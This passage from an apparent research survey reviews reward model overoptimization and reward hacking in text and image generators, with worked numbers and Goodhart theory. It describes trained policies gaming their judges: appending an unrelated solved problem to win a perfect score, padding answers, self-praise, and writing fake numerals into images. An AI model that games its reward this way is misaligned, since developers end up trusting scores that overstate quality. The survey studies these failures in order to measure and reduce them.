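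Suppose a rubric for a question about a minor burn assigns 5 points to advice to cool it under running water, 3 points to naming two signs that call for a doctor, and −2 points to recommending butter. Avoiding the negative item earns 2 points, so an answer that gives the cooling advice, names one sign and doesn't recommend butter scores $(5+0+2)/10=0.7$. If the verifier wrongly counts one sign as two, the same answer scores 1.0. An empty answer scores 0.2 because it doesn't recommend butter.

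### Accuracy as a judge and value as a reward

People usually argue for generative reward models by citing their accuracy on fixed sets of answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tested whether that accuracy produces better policies. They trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human-labelled examples, starting from the same Llama models. The generative models ranked pairs of answers much more accurately, but most of this advantage disappeared when the team used them to train policies. AlpacaEval2 uses an AI judge to compare a policy's answers with those of a reference model. On this benchmark, the policy won 31.4% of comparisons after training with a 3-billion-parameter generative model and 30.5% after training with a scalar one. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 35.8% and 33.2%. On another benchmark, WildBench, the policy trained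 with the larger generative model did slightly worse than the one trained with the scalar model.

The team attributes the problem to how verdicts are converted into numbers. After reasoning, a reward model tends to assign its verdict a probability close to 1, so a slightly better answer and a much better one get almost the same reward. The team instead had the reward model compare each output with several others and used its number of wins as the reward. With eight votes per comparison, this raised the best AlpacaEval2 result from 35.8% to 41.3%. In these runs, how developers used a generative reward model therefore mattered more than whether the reward model was generative or scalar.

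These are final win rates, so they don't show whether quality had peaked earlier or how far the proxy reward overstated it. The same limitation applies to the results in *SHE* (2025), which trained a policy to judge the relevance of e-commerce search results. The policy scored 77.66 with a generative reward model and 77.31 with a scalar one.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tracked quality throughout training on creative writing, and compared reasoning judges with generative judges that answer immediately. The gold reward came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was correct on 79% of held-out pairs. This model labelled the training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then learned by online DPO from the smaller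 judges' verdicts on fresh pairs of stories.

Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered at once, at every size, but they did worse as rewards. In seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak gold reward. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one run, the policy climbed to 803 points and ended at 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had received no special training.

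More training could also make a reasoning judge a worse reward. Further training of a 4-billion-parameter judge raised its agreement with the gold model from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version produced a better policy. Larger judges generally helped, even when larger than the policy, although the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion one. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked highest and earliest, at about step 130. The next largest peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. The earlier comparisons of policy size had found no such pattern, so whether larger policies exploit a reward sooner may depend on the kind of reward.

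Reasoning itself may not have caused these results. The reasoning judges were trained with RL and the others to imitate labels, so the training method could also explain the difference. The gold model also answered without reasoning, and may have favoured judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare 80 pairs of stories from peak checkpoints, it chose the policy trained without reasoning 52.5% of the time, which is consistent with chance. In one setting, the gold model rated that policy highly even though 94% of the stories from its peak checkpoint opened with the same line, which a reader would surely notice.

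Generative rewards can also fail outright. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies trained on mathematics problems learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem to their solutions. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on test problems fell to near zero. This happened when the answer format was unrestricted. A generative judge reads the policy's text as part of its instructions and evidence, so that text can change which question the judge answers.

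The claim that generative and reasoning reward models are more robust therefore rests mainly on their benchmark accuracy. In the experiments that optimized a policy against them, they had only a small advantage over scalar models, and the more accurate reasoning judges usually did worse than the less accurate ones. But neither Wang, Zhu and colleagues nor Raychev and colleagues compared how the proxy–gold gap changed during optimization for a scalar and a generative reward model. Their results are a reason to doubt the claim, but they don't establish that generative and reasoning reward models are less robust.

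### Weak and strong rubric verifiers

Rubrics break a judgment into small questions, which should leave a verifier less room for error. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much protection this gives by training their 7-billion-parameter policy separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical settings. The gold reward came from a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which applied the same criteria to the same answers.

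On the initial policy's answers, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. It wrongly credited criteria more often than it wrongly rejected them, especially in science, where the rates were 20% and 4% of all criteria.

Under the weak verifier, proxy reward rose sharply and the panel's reward rose much less. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. These declines are small, so most of the gap between the two rewards came from proxy gains that the panel's reward did not match. Under the strong verifier, the two rewards stayed close.

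The team's main measure is the exploitation rate, which is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by their points, that the whole panel rejects. The team also used this rate to compare policy sizes.

| Subject | Weak verifier, start | Weak verifier, end | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The rates at the start are high partly because verifiers can give inconsistent verdicts on borderline criteria, and a change from fail to pass counts as a new credit even when the answer is no better. The rise during training is therefore more informative than the level. It could come from the policy exploiting more errors or having fewer real improvements left to make, since both raise the rejected share of new credits. The measure will also miss some false credits because it requires all three panel members to reject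 a criterion.

On HealthBench, the weak-verifier policy's score declined after step 200, while the strong-verifier policy's score held steady. The team reports that the weak-verifier policy lost 25% of its gain, but its scores (0.214 at the start, 0.293 at the peak and 0.277 at the end) imply a loss of about 20%.

### How the verifiers failed

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They sorted the cases into three types, which the burn rubric can illustrate.

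| Type of failure | Share of cases | What the verifier does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Accepts part of what the criterion requires | The rubric asks for two warning signs and the answer names one |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | Fills in something the answer never states | The rubric asks why cooling helps and the answer only recommends it |
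| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | The rubric asks for running water and the answer recommends a cool cloth |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types appeared in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. The team concludes that these are general weaknesses of checking text against rubrics. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations of all the errors, and its instructions assumed that the verifier had been fooled. Some of the similarity could come from how GPT-5.4 describes mistakes.

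### How well the panel matches people

The reliability of the exploitation rates depends on the panel's accuracy, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a grader's F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for met and unmet criteria. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

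| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agrees with human graders only about as well as they agree with one another, and no better than the strong verifier does. So when the panel rejects a criterion that the strong verifier credited, there is no strong reason to assume the panel is right, and some of the 15–28% exploitation under that verifier may be the panel's own error. The contrast between the weak and strong verifiers is more reliable, because the experts' judgments also favoured the strong one and HealthBench gave the same result.

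The check has two other limits. The experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by a policy trained to satisfy a verifier. Such a policy may make errors that are harder to judge. The three panel members may also share mistakes, since each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Even a perfect verifier can only check what the rubric mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with those of the initial policy. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the initial policy on 78.4% without it.

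| Quality | Initial policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. About 90% of their weight was on what an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the criteria about content to 42.5%, while its success rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length.

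Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to make more factual claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. The policy seems to have added errors mainly by saying more. This is a correlation, and the team did not test whether training on a rubric with different weights would remove the problem.

The judges' instructions may have enlarged the disagreement. When judging without the rubric, they were told to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes what the rubric encouraged. No humans compared the two policies. The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where 76% of the weight was on content. The judges without the rubric preferred the initial policy on 57% of the HealthBench prompts with a clear result,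 and the average overall score fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

A stronger verifier reduced this problem. With GPT-5.4 as the only judge and no rubric, training in medicine lowered the overall score by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. Verifier errors therefore cause some of the harm seen without a rubric, but fixing only the verifier would leave the rest.

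### Planting known biases in a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by planting one bias at a time, as described earlier. Its test bed, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b.$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$, the gold reward, is the judge's ordinary score from 0 to 1. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the output has the favoured feature and to 0 if not. With $\alpha=0.5$, the feature counts for as much as half the full range of the clean score. The policy was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The team planted four biases, one per run, in an instruction-following task (VerInstruct) and a medical one (HealthBench).

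They dated the start of exploitation to when there was a clear gap between the biased and clean scores and a substantial share of the top-scoring outputs had the favoured feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Favoured feature | Start on VerInstruct (step) | Start on HealthBench (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| A warm or reassuring tone | Not exploited | 68 |
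| A fixed three-part format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The policy found a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to occur in good answers. The team measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful outputs. The ratio was about 1, meaning no association, for the three biases that the policy exploited earliest, and just over 0.5 for self-praise, which was rarer in good answers. This explanation is plausible because RL that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them, but it rests on only six runs. A larger bonus also made exploitation start earlier. On HealthBench, raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start for favoured phrases from step 133 to step 70.

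How fast a bias then spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. In five of the six exploited settings, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which the untrained policy produced only 66% of the time when asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made little difference for the format, whose frequency took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% whatever the value of $\alpha$.

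Two members of the team checked the clean judge by scoring outputs from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The check was small and the scorers knew the project, so independent benchmarks are a useful addition. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 31.7 to 33.3. Training with a bias lowered it to 27.3 for favoured words, 27.3 for the format and 23.7 for self-praise. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bias, to 44.4 with favoured phrases and to 43.2 with a warm tone, but fell to 36.1 with self-praise. Self-praise, the bias that the policy took longest to discover, did the most harm in both tasks.

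## Image and video generators trained on learned rewards

Reward model exploitation is easier to see in images than in text, where people often have to read outputs closely to notice it, but researchers have measured it less precisely in images. They have no agreed gold reward for images, so they usually score the results with a second reward model not used in training.

### How a reward model scores and changes an image generator

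Most of these experiments use diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of steps, often 50, following a text prompt $c$. If $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps to go, the next image is a draw from a normal distribution,

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\;\sigma_t^2 I\big),$$

where the network with parameters $\theta$ predicts the mean $\mu_\theta$.

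The reward model scores the finished image $x_0$. The LAION aesthetic predictor, trained on 176,000 human ratings, scores images from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) were trained on people's choices between two images for the same prompt, so their scores also reflect how well the image matches the prompt.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as an action. The probability of a finished image is very hard to compute, but the probability of each step follows from the formula above. DDPO generates images, scores them and makes the steps that led to high scores more probable, using the same kind of clipping as PPO. It uses only the score, so it works with any reward, including the size of the image file.

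Most reward models are neural networks, so a developer can also calculate how each colour value in the image affects the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, pass this information back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}\,r(x_0,c).$$

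DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than RL. It worked best when the gradient passed through only the last few steps, or even only the last one, because gradients through all the steps became unstable.

Guidance leaves the parameters unchanged and nudges each image towards a higher score while the generator is producing it. The nudges depend on an estimate of the finished image, which is unreliable while the image is still mostly noise. In a small test by Black and colleagues with the prompt "wolf", guidance raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, and DDPO raised it to 6.63. Guidance also took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for ordinary generation. But guidance needs no training run. Fine-tuning has to start again for every new model and reward, as *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out.

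### Why gradients lead to the reward model's errors

With RL, the policy receives one score per image, and training finds what raises that score by trial and error. The reward model's gradient instead gives a direction for changing every colour value at once, including changes that raise the score without improving the picture.

An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Suppose changing one value by a single brightness level alters the aesthetic score by a millionth of a point. Changing every value by one level in the direction that raises the score would add about 0.8 points, although nobody would see the difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.001.

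Clark and colleagues deliberately demonstrated this kind of weakness by training a generator on an image classifier's gradients so that the classifier would mistake one animal for another. When prompted for a mouse, the generator mostly kept the mouse's shape but gave it cat-like textures, which fooled the classifier.

Fine-tuning offers some protection against reward exploits, because the generator has to produce them with the same parameters it uses for every image. Methods that optimize a single image directly don't have this restriction, and *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) warns that they tend to get high rewards with meaningless noise patterns.

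RL can also exploit a reward model's errors. Black and colleagues trained a generator to draw a given number of animals, using a vision-language model to check the result. The generator learned to add text to its images that resembled the requested number. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

### Collapse in variety and style

In both 2023 studies, images improved and then deteriorated. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on 45 animal names with the aesthetic predictor as the reward. The images got better at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Black and colleagues rewarded images that were hard to compress, and their generator ended up producing noise with no recognizable content. They picked by eye the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, and left overoptimization for future work.

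Changes in style appeared well before collapse. Training with DDPO to raise the aesthetic score turned natural-looking photographs into artistic drawings, probably because the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork. Training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic. A DRaFT model trained on a mixture of rewards added detail even when the prompt was for a simple drawing. Training also brought real gains. The same DRaFT model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, which the original model did less than half the time.

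Maximizing an average score leads to collapse because the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring image every time. If the reward ignores the prompt, the same image could score highest whichever animal the prompt names. Clark and colleagues tried randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's inputs or units during training (dropout), but the images still collapsed. Adding a reward for differences between images increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could produce overly stylized pictures.

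A KL penalty does little to preserve variety. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\alpha$, $p_{\text{tar}}$, weights the original generator's images by $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward. Any other policy $p$ scores lower on the penalized objective by $\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{tar}})$. Suppose that $p_{\text{tar}}$ spreads its probability equally over 100 kinds of image. A policy that produces only one kind, but matches $p_{\text{tar}}$ within that kind, has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. Its score is only $4.6\alpha$ lower, which is very little when the penalty is weak.

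*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) gives this tendency as a reason fine-tuned generators lose variety. In a simple two-dimensional example, both RL and direct gradients missed some clusters in the target distribution. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) also cites unreliable gradients from the reward model as a cause.

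### Scoring with a reward model kept out of training

Black and colleagues trained one generator on four prompts using the preference model ImageReward as the reward, then scored its images with a held-out model, the LAION aesthetic predictor. Within 25,000 reward queries, the aesthetic score dropped for one prompt, "four wolves in the park". They judged the overoptimization to be mild. The test was small, and the aesthetic predictor could not detect a wrong number of wolves.

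Clark and colleagues reported final scores for larger runs. All the fine-tuned models in the table started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the fastest version of DRaFT.

| Generator | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, before fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best of the other generators compared | 0.2786 |
| Fine-tuned on PickScore | 0.2870 |
| Fine-tuned on HPSv2, using prompts from another dataset | 0.3349 |
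| Fine-tuned on HPSv2 | 0.3536 |

Training on HPSv2 with prompts from another dataset kept 78% of the gain in HPSv2 score, while training on PickScore achieved only 21% of it. The gain depended much more on the reward model than on the prompts, which suggests reward exploitation more than ordinary overfitting. People might prefer images that score well on PickScore for reasons that HPSv2 misses, so the 21% doesn't measure how much of the improvement was real.

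Fine-tuning on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by about nine times Dreamlike Photoreal's lead over the original model. An improvement that large is hard to believe without human ratings. The images had probably moved outside the range where HPSv2 is informative.

The same team trained on HPSv2, measured the results with PickScore, and compared three ways to limit the damage: stopping early, adding a KL penalty, and weakening the fine-tuning after training. For the third, they trained a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA), then multiplied these by a number below one. This preserved the PickScore result better than the other two methods. It also takes little compute, because a developer can try many strengths on one trained model.

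In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used held-out scoring as their main measure and called it cross-reward generalization. They plotted the held-out score against the training reward to compare methods at the same level of training reward. They used three pairs: training on the aesthetic score and checking with ImageReward, training on HPSv2 and checking with PickScore, and training on PickScore and checking with HPSv2.

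They count both a fall and a slow rise in the held-out score as overoptimization, which is broader than the usual definition. The results are shown as curves without a table of scores, so it is easier to rank the methods than to estimate how much quality was lost. DDPO learned faster with 100 parameter updates per round of samples than with two, but it overoptimized more.

The team also compared images with nearly equal aesthetic scores of about 7. DDPO's images shared similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". Images from AlignProp, which uses gradients much as DRaFT does, had a fixed painting style. Two policies with equal proxy reward can therefore lose variety in different ways.

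Zhang and colleagues suspected that rewarding only the finished image was part of the problem. Their method, TDPO, trains a small network called a critic to estimate a reward for each denoising step. A variant, TDPO-R, also resets the critic's active units every ten rounds. Both had better held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp at the same training reward, including on animals absent from training. Resetting the active units helped more than a KL penalty, while resetting the inactive ones made overoptimization worse. The researchers suggest that active units overfit early experience. They list only one random seed for these runs, so the differences between versions may partly be chance.

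### What a held-out score can miss

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy learned from the gold model's labels, whereas a held-out image reward model and the one used for training usually learn separately from different human judgments. As with text, errors that the two share can hide a fall in true quality. This is a particular concern for HPSv2 and PickScore, which are both fine-tuned from the same image–text model, OpenCLIP-H. These two models make up two of the three pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, and Clark and colleagues also used them in their LoRA comparison. If both give high scores to saturated, detailed pictures, neither score will show that a generator has gone too far in that direction.

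The opposite error is also possible, because a fall in the held-out score may only mean that the two models reward different qualities, especially when one scores beauty and the other scores whether the image fits the prompt.

An average of scores for single images also cannot detect a loss of variety, because a generator that always produces the same excellent picture would get an excellent held-out score. Kim and colleagues therefore added two measures of how much the images differ from one another.

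Their method, DAS, aims to sample from $p_{\text{tar}}$ without training. It develops several candidate images in parallel, nudges each towards a higher predicted score, and periodically drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. The reward has little influence at first, when predictions of the finished image are poor, and full influence by the end. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS matched or exceeded the target rewards of fine-tuned models while keeping held-out scores and variety close to those of guidance methods.

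Sampling correctly from $p_{\text{tar}}$ keeps kinds of image from going missing, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates an image by $\delta$, $p_{\text{tar}}$ makes that image $e^{\delta/\alpha}$ times as probable as it should be, relative to accurately rated images. With a small enough $\alpha$, even a perfect sampler would mostly produce overrated images.

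### Newer generators

Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which a network learns the direction from noise to a finished image. The path is normally deterministic, so Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, adds randomness to let RL explore. According to *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the advantage of image $i$ in a group generated from the same prompt is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Subtracting the group's mean score removes any error that affects all images for a prompt equally, and such errors don't affect best-of-n either. But dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify small errors. If three of four images get the same score and the fourth scores higher, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73 whether it leads by 0.01 or by 1. A small scoring error can therefore influence training as much as a real difference in quality. *CANDOR* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's actual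 code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which reduces this problem when scores for other prompts vary more.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports side effects of reward training in Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model. Rewarding legible text raised the accuracy of text in images from 0.58 to 0.91, but made the images slightly less attractive. Training on PickScore tended to reduce image quality. These losses appeared even with the paper's own method, which was meant to limit reward hacking and scored better on quality than Flow-GRPO.

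### Comparison with the curves for text

The image experiments support the same general pattern as the text experiments, but they don't locate the peak in comparable units. Black and colleagues plotted scores against the number of reward queries, and Zhang and colleagues plotted one reward against another. Neither measured how quality changed with KL divergence, so their results can't be used to test Gao and colleagues' formulas.

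Measuring the divergence is possible when each denoising step adds noise. For two generators that use the same noise level, the total over all steps is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mu_{\text{pre}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right],$$

where $\mu_{\text{pre}}$ is the original generator's prediction and the average is over the fine-tuned generator's own samples. This is an upper limit on the divergence between the finished images, because different paths can lead to the same picture. The formula breaks down for samplers that add no noise along the way, including the one Clark and colleagues used. Their penalty was the squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions in the last step, which can't be converted into the nats reported for text.

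None of these three teams had people rate images from successive stages of training. Such ratings would show whether a change in style is a loss of quality, and whether held-out scores fall before or after people notice a decline. Raters would need to see sets of images as well as single ones, or they would miss the collapse in variety.

The experiments also cover only still images. Developers can apply the same training methods to video and audio generators, but true quality could peak at a different point. A video reward model has to judge movement and consistency between frames, which gives a policy other errors to exploit.

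## Why true quality turns down

Overoptimization occurs in text, games and images, but the curves of true quality alone do not show why. Several kinds of reward model error could make true quality fall, and they need different remedies. For example, extra labels average out random noise but do little once the policy has moved to outputs the labels never covered.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. A reward model that favours long answers could show any of them.

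- The regressional effect occurs when the proxy is true quality plus noise. Suppose the reward model uses length as a rough guide to quality, and some answers are longer than equally good ones by chance. The highest-scoring answer probably owes part of its score to that luck.
- The extremal effect occurs when the proxy tracks quality in the ordinary range but not beyond it. If longer answers are better among training answers of 50 to 300 words, the reward model may give its highest score to a rambling answer of 2,000 words.
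- The causal effect occurs when the proxy and quality merely share a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words does not add information.
- The adversarial effect occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. A policy that had worked out the reward model's taste for length could pad its answers on purpose.

The length examples for the extremal and causal effects come from Gao and colleagues. In their other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, optimized policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The researchers expected the causal effect to look much like noise in their curves, and they thought their policies were too weak to produce the adversarial effect. That leaves noise and the extremal effect as possible causes of the downturn they measured.

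### Why ordinary noise cannot cause a decline

Let $X$ be an output's gold reward and $\hat X = X+Z$ its proxy reward, where the noise $Z$ is independent of $X$. If both are normally distributed, the best prediction of $X$ from $\hat X$ is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of $X$ and $\hat X$ divided by the variance of $\hat X$. The covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, because the noise is independent, so

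$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Gao and colleagues also prove that this holds approximately when the noise has some other distribution but stays within narrow limits.

Suppose gold reward has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. The slope of expected gold reward against proxy reward is then 0.8. An output with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2.4, and one with a proxy reward of 5 has an expected gold reward of 4. The shortfall grows from 0.6 to 1, but the second output is still the better choice. With noisier labels the slope might drop to 0.5 or 0.1, but it cannot be negative.

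Under these assumptions, gold reward always rises with proxy reward, but more slowly. The measured curves turn down, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks the assumptions or another effect is involved.

### Reading the effects from the fitted coefficients

Gao and colleagues suggest that each coefficient in their fitted formulas reflects a different effect. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ is the slope of the linear part of the gold reward curve. They interpret the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart. For example, if proxy reward rose by 1.2 per unit of distance and $\alpha$ were 0.9, a quarter of the predicted gain would be due to noise, and the noise variance would be one-third of the gold reward variance.

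"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that $\beta$, the coefficient that bends the curve down, comes mostly from the extremal effect. If so, $\beta$ falls as reward models grow because larger ones handle unusual outputs better. Repeated rounds of training with fresh labels would also counter the extremal effect but not the noise, because the predicted gain from extra rounds depends on $\beta$ and not on $\alpha$.

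This is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, and the experiment did not measure either effect separately. It works better for best-of-n than for RL. Under best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the slope of the curve at its start, where few outputs are extreme. Under RL, $\alpha$ is only the average gain per unit of distance at $d=1$, a point that depends on the unit of divergence. Converting from nats to bits raises $\alpha/\beta$ by 0.18 without changing the curve, so the split between "regressional" and "extremal" loss under RL is partly arbitrary.

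### Noise with rare, large errors

Noise with rare, large errors can produce a peak in true quality even when the noise is independent of quality. Suppose that gold reward follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy matches it exactly, except that the proxy adds 10 points to a random one in 1,000 outputs. With best-of-100 sampling, the pool rarely contains such an output, and the selected outputs have an average gold reward of 2.3. At $n=1{,}000$, the pool usually contains at least one, and the average drops to 1.4.

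However, errors that are independent of quality can never push average quality below its starting point, whatever their distribution. A better output is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so the selected outputs are at least as good on average as a random draw. The same is true of the ideal policy under a KL penalty, because it gives more weight to outputs with higher scores.

Some measured declines go below the starting point. With the weakest reward model that Huang and colleagues tested, for example, accuracy on GSM8K fell below the initial policy's. Errors unrelated to quality cannot explain that result, so the reward model must have overrated wrong solutions more than right ones, at least among the solutions it ranked highest.

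### When a KL penalty fails to protect

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the tails of the reward error distribution affect a policy trained with a KL penalty. It proves that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy, while being no more useful than that policy.

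An example shows how this is possible. Let the chance that an output of the initial policy scores above $t$ be $t^{-3}$, so that scores above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$. Now change the policy to produce such an output once in every 1,000 answers, and otherwise leave it alone. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 1,000. The KL divergence is roughly

$$0.001\times\log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-18}}-0.001\approx 0.03 \text{ nats}.$$

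999 out of every 1,000 answers are unchanged. More generally, producing outputs with reward above $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$ raises the average reward by at least about $\sqrt t$ and the KL divergence by about $2.5\log t/\sqrt t$ nats. As $t$ grows, the gain in reward grows without limit and the added divergence goes to zero, so no fixed penalty strength will prevent the exploit.

With a lighter tail, the exploit requires more KL divergence. If the chance of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, each point of average reward gained this way adds about one nat of divergence when $t$ is large, so a penalty of more than one point per nat outweighs the gain. With a normal distribution, the divergence added per point keeps rising with $t$. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

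They also searched for token sequences that real reward models score extremely, and the results were consistent with light tails. This makes the specific failure they describe seem less likely, but it does not show that a KL penalty prevents overoptimization, because their favourable result assumes that errors are independent of quality. The search also cannot rule out a heavy tail among outputs too rare for it to reach.

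### One rare overrated output is enough

Errors in the reward model do not need to be large to lower true quality if they favour bad outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that is strongest in the worst output.

| Output | Probability under the initial policy | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
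|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A reward model can correlate strongly with true quality and still give the worst output the highest score. In an example from Gans, proxy reward and true quality have a correlation of 0.88 on outputs from the initial policy, but the worst output scores highest, by 0.02. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy comes to produce only that output, and true quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

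The same numbers also give a full best-of-n curve. The method returns C whenever the pool contains it, which has probability $1-0.98^n$. It returns B only if all $n$ draws are B, and otherwise returns A. Average true quality is therefore

$$0.4+0.5\times0.98^n-0.3\times0.49^n.$$

| Samples, n | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
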